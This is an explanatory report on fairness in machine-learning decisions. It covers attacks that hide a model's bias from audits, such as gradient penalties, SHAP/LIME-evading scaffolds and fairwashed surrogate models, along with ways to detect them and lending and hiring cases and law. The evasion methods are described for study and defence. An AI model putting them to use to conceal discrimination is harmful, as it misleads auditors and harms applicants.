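People often check a model for bias by looking at the attribution for the protected attribute and treating a low value as reassuring. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) showed how to defeat this check. They continued training already trained neural networks with a penalty on the protected attribute's gradient, meaning how much the prediction error changes when the attribute changes slightly. They did this for ten combinations of dataset and attribute, drawn from census, German credit, bank marketing and COMPAS records.

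The penalty lowered the attribute's importance under all six attribution methods tested. On the census data, SHAP originally ranked sex among the five most important features for an average of 3,821 people. After retraining with the penalty, the average was 0.1, or one person in ten runs. Six measures of fairness showed no consistent change, with the retrained models more unfair for some attributes and less unfair for others, so the low attributions could not be used to judge fairness.

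The trick lowered test accuracy by two to six points and changed 7% to 19% of test predictions. Dimanov and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, but a lender would notice if a tenth of its applicants got different decisions.

A gradient can miss the influence of sex because the data record only two values for it. The network can be insensitive to small changes around each value and still give men and women different scores. Dimanov and colleagues infer that their networks still used the attribute, since those networks were more accurate than ones trained with the attribute held constant. An auditor who can query the model can check more directly by switching each applicant's recorded sex and counting the decisions that change.

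Even that check misses proxies. In an example from the same paper, a model doesn't use age, so changing an applicant's recorded age never changes the decision. Yet the model approves the two older applicants who deserve approval and refuses the only young applicant, who also deserves it. The gap in true positive rates between the age groups is 100 percentage points.

Begley and colleagues repeated this test by retraining their census model with a penalty on the difference in its output when they switched a person's sex. The network stopped using sex and its accuracy did not change, but the gap between the sexes fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. A lender could call this retraining a fairness constraint, and the attribution of zero for sex would seem to support the claim. A list of changed decisions would show that the retraining had little effect, because fewer than 2% of the decisions changed.

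### What the sum of the shares can reveal

The fairness Shapley values divide the gap between the groups' average scores among the features, and they still add up to that gap when a developer hides the model's use of sex. An auditor could calculate the gap without them and use it to catch a lender that falsely claims to have closed it. But the gap doesn't show whether the lender has a good reason to use the features that produce it, and it may not match the gap in approvals. Suppose every man scores 0.55, while half the women score 0.95 and half score 0.15. Both sexes average 0.55, so the shares add up to zero, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 approves all the men and only half the women. Calculating the shares from decisions instead of scores would reveal this gap.

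A more complex attack can leave the sum intact and make every share wrong. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a method by Slack and colleagues that pairs a biased model with a harmless one. SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method, query a model with artificial records made by altering some of a real person's features. These records often look unlike any in the training data. The method detects them and sends them to the harmless model, while real applicants get the biased model's decision.

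Suppose a lender does this with a ten-feature model whose 20-point gap is caused entirely by sex. The detector works perfectly, and the harmless model has no gap. To calculate the fairness Shapley values, an auditor restores each applicant's own features one at a time. Until the last feature is restored, the detector classifies the applicant as artificial, so the harmless model is used and the gap stays at zero. All 20 points then appear together, and the auditor credits them to the last feature. Each feature is last in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets 2 points, which add up to the correct total even though sex should have received all 20.

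*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated Slack and colleagues' attack to see whether measures of explanation quality could detect it. One measure, AXE, always rated explanations that named the discriminatory feature better than those that named a harmless one. This is encouraging, although the test covered models already known to discriminate.

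### Explaining an unfair model with a fairer one

A company can also leave its model unchanged and falsify the summary of it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. In the paper's main scenario, a company facing an audit publishes a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one but has a smaller gap between groups. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of cases in which it matches the real model's decision.

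Robin's lender could already mislead an auditor by continuing to use the baseline model while presenting the constrained model as a summary of how it makes decisions. The summary would have 90% fidelity to the baseline and show a gap of two points, although the baseline's actual gap is twelve.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still hide a large gap between groups, because a few disagreements with the model are enough to remove it. With two groups of equal size, reversing 5% of all decisions is enough to remove a ten-point gap, so a surrogate with 95% fidelity could show no gap at all.

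Aïvodji and colleagues searched for short rule lists that agreed with a random forest and had a small gap in positive predictions. They chose the list with the highest fidelity to the forest among those that at least halved its gap.

| | Census income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the real model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap in the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity | 90.8% | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance also gave misleading results when applied to the rule lists. On the census data, sex was the second most important feature in the real model but the least important in the rule list. On the reoffending data, race ranked fifth in the real model and thirteenth in the rule list. The census result is more worrying, because an auditor should reject the reoffending rule list for getting a quarter of the model's decisions wrong.

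Explanations for individuals were even easier to falsify. The researchers took 2,634 women who had received unfavourable predictions from the census model. Among people similar to each woman, the model's predictions showed a clear gap between the sexes. For every woman, the researchers found a rule list that gave her the same prediction but showed no gap among those similar people. A woman who received such an explanation could not tell that it was false, though comparing it with other women's explanations might help, because different lists could contradict one another.

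A falsified summary might be expected to fail on new people, or when the company updates its model. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested both ideas on four datasets and four types of model. They trained logistic regression surrogates with at most half the real model's gap. Fidelity was above 96% on bank marketing data, 92% on census data, 90% on credit default data and 81% on COMPAS. (The credit figure means little, because the real models' gaps there were at most 0.04.)

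The surrogates did about as well on people who were not in their training data. They also transferred between models. On the census data, one surrogate matched 95% of a neural network's decisions and 93% to 95% of those made by three other types of model. A drop in fidelity is therefore an unreliable sign of fairwashing.

These surrogates come from the same software developers use to impose real fairness constraints, including Agarwal and colleagues' game-based method. The only difference is that the training labels are the unfair model's decisions instead of past outcomes. Any improvement that helps a fairness constraint hold for new applicants would also make a fairwashed summary harder to detect.

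### Catching a false summary

Fidelity is more useful when the auditor calculates it separately for different groups. In *Washing the Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) built a detector, FRAUD-Detect, that measures how much a surrogate's fidelity varies between groups. They found much more variation in fairwashed surrogates than in honest ones. The detector also worked against an adversary who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

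The lender's example shows where to look. Suppose again that it uses the baseline and presents the constrained model as a summary.

| Real decision | Applicants | Summary agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 300 | 260 | 87% |
| Men refused | 200 | 185 | 92.5% |
| Women approved | 240 | 230 | 96% |
| Women refused | 260 | 225 | 87% |

Fidelity is 89% for men and 91% for women, so comparing the two would reveal little. Splitting each sex by decision shows that the summary is least accurate for approved men and refused women, because reversing those decisions narrows the gap in approval rates. Uneven fidelity is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud, since an honest summary can also fit some groups better than others.

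If the auditor has the real decisions and knows the applicants' sex, a simpler test is to calculate the gap from the decisions and compare it with the gap in the summary. Here the gap is twelve points in the decisions and two in the summary.

Both tests fail if the lender controls what the auditor sees. It could answer the auditor's queries with the fair model and use the unfair one for customers. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) considers an auditor who compares answers from a company's official interface with data collected elsewhere. The auditor can detect manipulation easily if they know how closely the two sources should agree, but otherwise has no defence against it. For a lender, the second source might be the decision letters applicants received.

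### When features are logically linked

An explanation given honestly can also mislead if it ignores which combinations of features are possible. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, use "constraints" to mean logical links between features, such as the fact that everyone on maternity leave has a job. They explain a decision with a minimal set of the person's features that guarantees it. If one such set covers everyone that another covers, plus others, they keep the broader one. They call an explanation fair if it contains no protected feature.

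In one example, an agency offers free training to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave, and maternity leave is a protected feature. Only people with jobs can be on maternity leave, so being unemployed guarantees a place and the decision is fair. An explanation that ignores this link between employment and maternity leave has to mention both conditions, so accepting an unemployed person appears to depend on the protected feature.

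The opposite can also happen. An adoption agency records whether a child is the same race as each of two prospective parents, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Cooper and Bousdira assume that the agency is allowed to consider whether the child matches each parent, but not whether the couple is mixed-race. The agency approves a couple if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other.

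Parents who are both the same race as the child must be the same race as each other, even though matching the child to both parents seems to be a fair reason for approval. Working through the possible combinations shows that the agency approves a couple exactly when the parents are the same race. The broadest explanation for an approval is therefore that the parents are the same race, which is a forbidden reason, so the decision is unfair.

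Some decisions have both fair and unfair explanations. If the agency approves only couples in which both partners match the child's race, it can explain every refusal by a failure to match. But no mixed-race couple can meet that condition, so being mixed-race also guarantees a refusal. Such a refusal counts as fair if one fair explanation is enough, but not if every explanation must be fair.

These are worked examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Cooper and Bousdira prove that links that involve only unprotected features can't change whether a decision has a fair explanation. An auditor can therefore start with links that involve a protected feature.

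The same problem can make a fairness constraint look effective when it has done nothing. Many models record sex as two features, "male" and "female", exactly one of which is true. Suppose a baseline model adds four points for "male" and none for "female". A retrained model adds four points for everyone and subtracts four for "female". The weight on "male" has fallen to zero, but every applicant gets the same score as before.

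### Whether explanations help people judge fairness

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who reads it. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to judge predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Some participants saw a logistic regression trained on the original COMPAS records, and others saw one trained on records that a pre-processing method had altered to reduce racial bias. This change moved the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Both models were about 67% accurate.

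Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

- **Influence:** how strongly the model weighs each feature
- **Demographic:** what share of past defendants in each category had the predicted outcome
- **Sensitivity:** which changes to this defendant would reverse the prediction
- **Case-based:** what share of identical past defendants had the predicted outcome, or the nearest case if none were identical

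Each participant saw predictions for six defendants and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly. For two of the six, switching the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction. This gives the experiment an objective standard, because a useful explanation should lead people to rate those two predictions as less fair than the others.

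Participants rated predictions that a different race would have reversed as less fair than other predictions, and they rated the model trained on altered data as fairer overall. They distinguished the two kinds of prediction significantly better with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations. This isn't surprising, since a sensitivity explanation directly shows that a different race would have reversed the prediction.

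People's existing opinions also affected the results. A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and this group did not rate the original model less fair than the altered one. Dodge and colleagues conclude that sensitivity explanations are the most effective at exposing racial disparity, but only for people who already object to the use of race.

The evidence for that conclusion is fragile. The combined effect of explanation style, training data and type of case was not significant (p = 0.66) until the researchers added participants' prior opinions to the analysis (p = 0.03). Each combination of model and explanation style had about 20 participants, so on average only six or seven in each group would have considered race acceptable.

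Participants who already trusted machine learning gave higher fairness ratings, especially when they saw an influence or demographic explanation. An explanation can persuade people that an unfair model is fair, so higher ratings don't show better judgement. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, warn that even a high-fidelity summary may not reflect a model's biases and can lead users to trust a model they shouldn't.

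Dodge and colleagues explained the model's predictions but not the fairness constraint. Participants who saw the altered model's prediction for a defendant did not see the original model's, so they couldn't tell what the pre-processing had changed. The 2026 parole experiment by Daish and colleagues explained only the supposed bias of the whole system, not a constraint.

To test an explanation of the constraint itself, researchers could show participants both models' decisions for some applicants and give half the participants the explanation. All participants would then try to identify which decisions changed among new applicants. The researchers could also include a sham constraint, such as Begley and colleagues' network with the influence of sex removed, to test whether the explanation helps people notice that almost nothing has changed.

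## Use in lending

In American lending, a fairness constraint usually takes the form of a search for a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that does the baseline's job about as well with a smaller gap between groups. The search comes from the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. The doctrine asks three questions:

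1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting default?
3. Could another model serve that need with less harm?

US law also forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex, so lenders can't set separate thresholds for these groups. The alternatives therefore don't use group membership to decide on applicants, although the lender may use group data to find them.

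### Finding the features behind a disparity

The traditional search starts with an explanation of which features contribute most to the gap. The lender then transforms or drops those features. For example, many lenders replaced income with the ratio of debt to income. This approach depends on the explanation being right and on the gap shrinking once the feature is gone.

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested both assumptions for the research organisation FinRegLab, working with Stanford University. They used American credit records from 2009 to 2017 and four main models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, XGBoost and a large neural network. Six technology companies and the researchers supplied 11 explanation tools, each of which identified the ten features that contributed most to the gap between minority applicants and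 others.

To check a named feature, the researchers resampled the applicants until both groups had the same distribution of that feature. They then ran the unchanged model and measured how far the ratio of approval rates rose. They compared the result with results from the same test on randomly chosen features.

| Type of tool | Tools | Beat random, one feature | Average rise in ratio | Beat random, top three | Average rise in ratio |
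|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, combined with correlation with minority status | 6 | 98% | 0.17 | 83% | 0.28 |
| LIME or permutation importance, combined in the same way | 2 | 88% | 0.17 | 94% | 0.30 |
| No measure of a feature's importance to the model | 3 | 19% | 0.06 | 38% | 0.18 |

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when someone shuffles a feature's values among applicants. The choice between SHAP and its alternatives mattered much less than whether the tool used any measure of feature importance. Two of the three weak tools used "leave one out" methods, which modify or remove one feature's values and measure the gap again. Lenders have widely used these methods with logistic regression.

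The test is easy to pass, because resampling applicants to equalise bankruptcies also changes everything correlated with bankruptcy. A feature the model ignores could pass if it correlates with features the model uses. In a stricter test, the researchers changed the ten named features directly and left the others alone. For logistic regression, the average approval ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.84. For XGBoost, it fell from 0.63 to 0.51, and only 4% of the tools' answers improved it, although the gap in average predicted risk narrowed slightly. A short list of features can therefore describe how the groups differ without showing what to change in a complex model.

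The most accurate tools produced largely similar lists, sharing nearly eight of ten features on the simple models and nearly six on the complex ones. But the same tool's lists for XGBoost and the large neural network shared only 3.6 features on average. An explanation of one model's disparity therefore does not reliably explain another's, even if both models were trained on the same records.

### Dropping features or searching automatically

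Blattner and colleagues then asked the companies for less discriminatory alternatives. Two companies recommended dropping the features most related to the disparity. With XGBoost, one recommendation narrowed the disparity but greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the disparity. This would be expected when hundreds of features overlap, because many proxies for minority status remain. Dropping features sometimes helped the logistic regression, but in that case the researchers had replaced the dropped features with new ones.

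Three automated searches did better. One changed the training objective to penalize the gap and varied the penalty's weight to produce a range of models. Another combined such a penalty with adversarial debiasing. The third tried many combinations of features and training settings without using group data, so someone else had to measure each candidate model's disparity.

The next table shows the fairest XGBoost model from each search when the lender approves every applicant with a predicted default risk below 20%. The figures are approximate, and the ratios are calculated from the approval rates.

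| | Minority applicants approved | Others approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| First alternative | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Second alternative | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Third alternative | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

Raising the ratio by 0.10 generally lowered AUROC by about 2.5 percentage points. The improvements persisted on a second set of applicants with a larger minority share. The third alternative approved many more people in both groups, so some of its apparent gain may come from predicting lower risk for everyone. A fair comparison would hold the number of approvals or the default rate constant. The study's error rates can't show whether this explains the gain, because the study reports that false refusals of minority applicants fell by 23 percentage points from 20%, which is impossible.

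The baselines also had not gone through a lender's usual fairness review, so they probably had more room for improvement than a model already in use. Still, the results suggest that a lender should first search for a fairer model and then explain how it differs from the baseline, because explaining the baseline's disparity doesn't reliably lead to a better model.

### Comparing two models at Upstart

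Upstart is an American company whose model approves and prices loans that banks and investors fund. The model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected that this could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. The three organisations appointed a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor.

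Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) contains an unusually detailed public comparison of a working credit model with possible replacements. It proceeded roughly as follows:

1. **Measure the disparity.** The approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, which triggered a search. The more common standard is 80%.
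2. **Train alternatives.** The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and many training settings, looking for smaller disparities at similar accuracy.
3. **Compare accuracy.** Upstart scores its models by their errors in predicting default and early repayment. The monitor compared each alternative's average error with the baseline's.
4. **Check other groups.** An alternative could not create a significant new disparity for another group, or significantly worsen an existing one.
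5. **Estimate the consequences.** The monitor calculated the effect on the number of loans and on the profits of the banks and investors.

Two candidates received most of the attention.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | higher | higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Average error (points) | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
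| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Ability to identify defaulters | the same | worse, mainly among riskier applicants |

The monitor favoured Model 2. The profit estimates assume that the baseline's predictions are exactly right, so every disagreement counts as the alternative's mistake, which probably overstates the losses. Upstart's records also contain only loans it approved, so nobody knows how many refused applicants would have repaid.

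The published comparison gives totals for each group. It doesn't show how many applicants would have lost an approval under Model 2 or what they had in common. The monitor could have found both by listing the changed decisions.

Upstart had meanwhile replaced its baseline, so the monitor recommended using the method for future updates rather than recommending Model 2. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, found no evidence that any single variable acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. The test could not detect variables that act as a proxy only in combination.

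Upstart had also made a correction that is much easier to explain. It grouped colleges by their graduates' average income, but adjusted the figures for colleges it called minority-serving institutions. If graduates of one of these institutions earned 10% more than the average for such institutions, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

### How much accuracy to give up

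Upstart adopted almost all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough. The monitor measured the baseline's error on five different parts of the data and found that the average had a standard error of 10 points. It treated any alternative within 10 points of the baseline as equally good for business purposes, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. Upstart wanted to compare each alternative directly with the baseline on each part of the data and reject any that was reliably worse.

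An invented example shows why the two rules conflict. Suppose the baseline's errors on five parts of the data are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's error is five points higher on each. The baseline's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative's average is 505, which is within one standard error of the baseline's, so it passes the monitor's rule. But it fails Upstart's rule because its error is higher on all five parts.

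Upstart has the better statistical argument, because some parts of the data are harder for both models to predict, and comparing the models directly removes that shared variation. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the lender does. With the 15 parts that Upstart normally uses, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just pass. A lender's duty to reduce disparity should not shrink because the lender measures accuracy more precisely.

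But a reliable difference can be too small to matter, and the monitor, Relman Colfax, found some evidence of this in a separate test. The monitor trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it beat the baseline on two of five parts of the later data. However, the monitor had used the later loans when choosing which variables to remove, which could have favoured the alternative.

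Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. Developers choose a baseline for its accuracy, so most alternatives will score slightly lower. Upstart replied that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that its method can substantially reduce disparities, a claim the monitor did not verify. The two sides ended the monitorship in March 2024 without agreeing.

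A lender could avoid much of this dispute by deciding in advance how large a loss of predictive performance matters. Some lenders already set a limit for rebuilding ageing models, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure of how well scores separate defaulters from repayers. A lender that accepts a loss of that size in an ageing model would find it hard to justify rejecting the same loss in a fairer one.

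### Whether US law still requires the search

For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised disparate impact. On April 22, 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes this "effects test" and states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, effective July 21. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

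The rule matters most for loans like Upstart's, which are not secured by a home. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own laws, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* leaves open the possibility that courts will disagree with the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

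The change may also make lenders less willing to explain a constraint. Before the change, Blattner and colleagues reported that some lenders avoided methods that use group data in training because they feared regulators would treat using these methods as intentional discrimination. A regulator that looks only for intentional discrimination gives those lenders more reason to worry about documents showing that they changed a model because of race or sex.

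### What a refused applicant learns in the US

The 2026 rule left in place a separate duty to explain refusals. A lender must give the specific principal reasons, and under Regulation B, failing to reach the required score doesn't count as one. The reasons must reflect factors the lender actually considered, but the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

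The commentary allows a lender to choose reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average applicant's. Robin lost five points for missed payments and three for income, so the notice would list those two factors but not job tenure, which still added four points under the constrained model. The notice would be correct and complete under the regulation, but it would omit the change that turned Robin's approval into a refusal.

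The bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on lenders that use complex algorithms to refuse credit. It said that a lender can't use its model's complexity to excuse vague or inaccurate reasons, or pick the closest reason on a sample form if that reason is not the real one. The guidance interprets a duty that comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing it would not remove the duty. It does not extend the duty to cover how the lender trained the model.

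The reasons also depend heavily on the model. When Blattner and colleagues used SHAP to find four reasons for each refusal, XGBoost and the large neural network had only 30% of the reasons in common on average. A lender that adopts a fairer alternative may therefore start giving similar applicants different reasons than before, and the notices will not show that anything has changed.

The reasons also do not necessarily show applicants how to get approved. The companies' tools suggested an average of 62 changes for each applicant the XGBoost model refused, and only 36% of these applicants would have been approved after making the changes.

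### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law requires more detail about the procedure. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how the assessment worked. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it actually applied to the person's data. If it believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

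The judgment doesn't require the company to disclose its algorithm, and a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation anyway. It suggests that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For example, the company could tell Robin that an income of £42,000 would have been enough, without mentioning the fairness constraint.

Whether the ruling applies to a fairness constraint probably depends on where the lender imposed it. If the lender set a higher threshold for men, sex was part of the data it used to decide, and an honest account of the procedure would have to mention the threshold. If the lender used sex only in training, it could describe the finished points system accurately without mentioning the constraint. The ruling does not clearly entitle Robin to the baseline model's decision in either case.

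Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, when the decision significantly affects someone. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help loan applicants much before then. Its wording also concerns the decision the lender made, so a lender could probably satisfy it without running a second model.

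The Act's rules on technical documentation come closer to requiring an account of the constraint. Developers of high-risk systems will have to record what the system is designed to optimise and the trade-offs they made to comply with the Act. A penalty on the gap between men and women would belong in that record, but the developer has to show the record only to the authorities and not to Robin.

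## Use in hiring

American employers can't legally use the simplest fairness correction, a separate threshold for each group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, to set different cut-offs for these groups, or to "otherwise alter the results" on that basis. Companies that sell hiring software therefore apply fairness constraints earlier, while choosing or training the model. The employer usually receives only the finished model and, without an unconstrained model to compare it with, can't tell which candidates the constraint affected.

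### What the law leaves open

Congress passed the ban, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), to end "race norming", the practice of converting each applicant's score to a percentile among applicants of the same race. Applicants of different races with the same raw score could therefore get different percentiles.

The same statute also prohibits disparate impact, and the same three questions apply as in lending. Congress wrote this prohibition into the statute, so a regulator can't remove it by rewriting a regulation, which is how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the one for lending.

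An employer that discovers a disparity after a test has few legal options. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, holding that an employer can discard results for that reason only if it has strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact. The Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

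Software companies rely on the distinction between transforming data or scores differently for each group and using group data only to build the model. In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) rule out the first and consider the second lawful. All five authors worked for HireVue, which sells interview software, so this is a vendor's interpretation of the law. A critic could reply that retraining a model to change its results by race also alters them on the basis of race.

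### Choosing among models at pymetrics

pymetrics, an American start-up, screened candidates with twelve short computer games based on psychological experiments. For each client, 50 to 100 successful employees played the games. A model then learned to distinguish them from a sample of other players, and candidates who played like the successful employees received higher scores.

Pymetrics applied the fairness constraint while searching for a model. Its software tried different combinations of game features to find one that predicted well with little disparity between groups. It tested models on a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each group. The lowest group pass rate had to be at least 80% of the highest, both when half the players passed and when only the top 30% did. If no model met this standard, pymetrics deployed none.

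Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined this process with unusual access to the source code, notebooks from seven client projects, and the full data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that race and sex were not inputs to the model. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the tests by submitting manipulated employee data.

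The audit found one weakness. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model, and pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer. Some groups also had more missing game data than others. pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players, which might not suit every group. When the auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps, the model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

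pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, before it saw the findings, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountability done well.

The audit was narrow, however. Both sides agreed in advance not to question the 80% standard or examine combined groups such as Black women. The auditors also didn't assess whether the games predict job performance, or check real applicants' results after deployment. That last check matters because the same set of players seems to have been used both to search for a model and to test the final one. Trying many models can produce one that passes partly by luck, although luck should have little effect with more than 10,000 players.

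Wilson and colleagues verified that the constraint was in force, but they didn't measure its effect. They could have done so by comparing the deployed model with the most predictive model that the search rejected. This would have shown which game features the constraint removed and which players passed or failed as a result.

### Penalising group differences in interview scores

Rottman and colleagues imposed fairness during training and reported more about its effect. They used video interviews from 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one American organisation. Human raters had made the hiring decisions, so the experiment did not affect who was hired. The researchers trained a model to predict later performance ratings, which were available for the 13,518 people hired. The model used 16,285 features of the interview transcripts, most of which recorded whether the applicant had said a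 particular word.

Such a model can easily learn proxies. For example, if managers rate men lower than women, the phrase "my husband" can predict higher ratings only because most people who say it are women.

The researchers added a penalty to the usual training objective:

β × the sum, over all groups, of (group's average score − overall average score)²

The fairness penalty covered ethnicity, sex and age together. Without it, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.556 with the performance ratings, and Black applicants scored 0.617 standard deviations below White applicants on average. With the penalty's multiplier, β, set to 100, the correlation fell to 0.482 and the gap fell to 0.046 standard deviations.

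These gaps are easier to interpret as pass rates. Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the employer passes 30% of White applicants. It would pass about 13% of Black applicants without the penalty and 28% with it, so the ratio of Black to White pass rates would rise from 0.42 to 0.95.

Removing features worked less well. After the researchers dropped the 4,000 features that contributed most to group differences relative to their predictive value, the gap was 0.073 and the correlation was only 0.418.

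The paper also shows how the penalty changed the weights of some individual features:

| Feature | No penalty | β = 0.3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1199 | 70.2 | 55.5 | 29.8 |
| Number 2881 | 48.0 | 44.1 | 24.0 |
| Number 326 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

An explanation needs this comparison with a baseline, but the features are numbered instead of named, so nobody outside the company can interpret it. Feature 326, in the last row, counted slightly against applicants in the baseline and in their favour under the penalty, because giving it more weight narrows the gap between groups. If it is a word with no bearing on teaching, it plays the same role as hair length in the hiring example from Lipton and colleagues.

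Two features of the data make the results less certain. HireVue's software inferred each applicant's group from names and video stills, and it was right about ethnicity 87% of the time. Misclassification usually makes groups look more alike than they are. The performance measure was also a single rating of perceived quality, on which Black teachers scored 0.44 standard deviations below White teachers. If part of that difference reflects the raters' prejudice, the model lost less accuracy in predicting actual quality than the drop in correlation suggests.

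### Re-ranking candidates on LinkedIn

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes how LinkedIn re-ranks candidates in recruiters' search results after its model has scored them.

Suppose a search finds equal numbers of qualified men and women. The model puts men in the first three places and the fifth, and women in the fourth, sixth and seventh. The company requires women to fill at least one of the first two places, two of the first four, and so on. A re-ranker that otherwise follows the scores would move the woman in fourth place to second and the woman in sixth to fourth. The men in second and third place would drop to third and fifth.

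The effect on each person is easy to explain because the new order can be compared with the original. The company could tell the man who dropped from second to third exactly which rule moved him. But the method uses each candidate's group to decide the order, and the 1991 Act forbids employers to do this with test scores. It is less clear whether the ban covers search results, since the people in them have not taken a test and may not have applied for a job.

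In a live experiment at LinkedIn, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and the company's business measures did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the system for all users of its recruiting product. The experiment counted searches, so it doesn't show how many candidates gained or lost a recruiter's attention, or whether more women were hired.

### What New York's audits reveal

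Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have a "bias audit" of them done every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead, because the law covers only one kind of bias, based on race and sex.

The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio.

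An audit that uses the median score as its cut-off can mislead if the employer is more selective. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal spread, with one group averaging a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio is 0.80 at a cut-off that half of the higher group passes, but 0.63 at one that only a tenth of that group passes. The audit could report the first figure while the employer makes decisions at the second cut-off.

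Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They report that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resemble the others, the figure is 28%.

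Many audits also contain little information about the employer that publishes them. The law allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or to use test data when there are too few real cases. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores.

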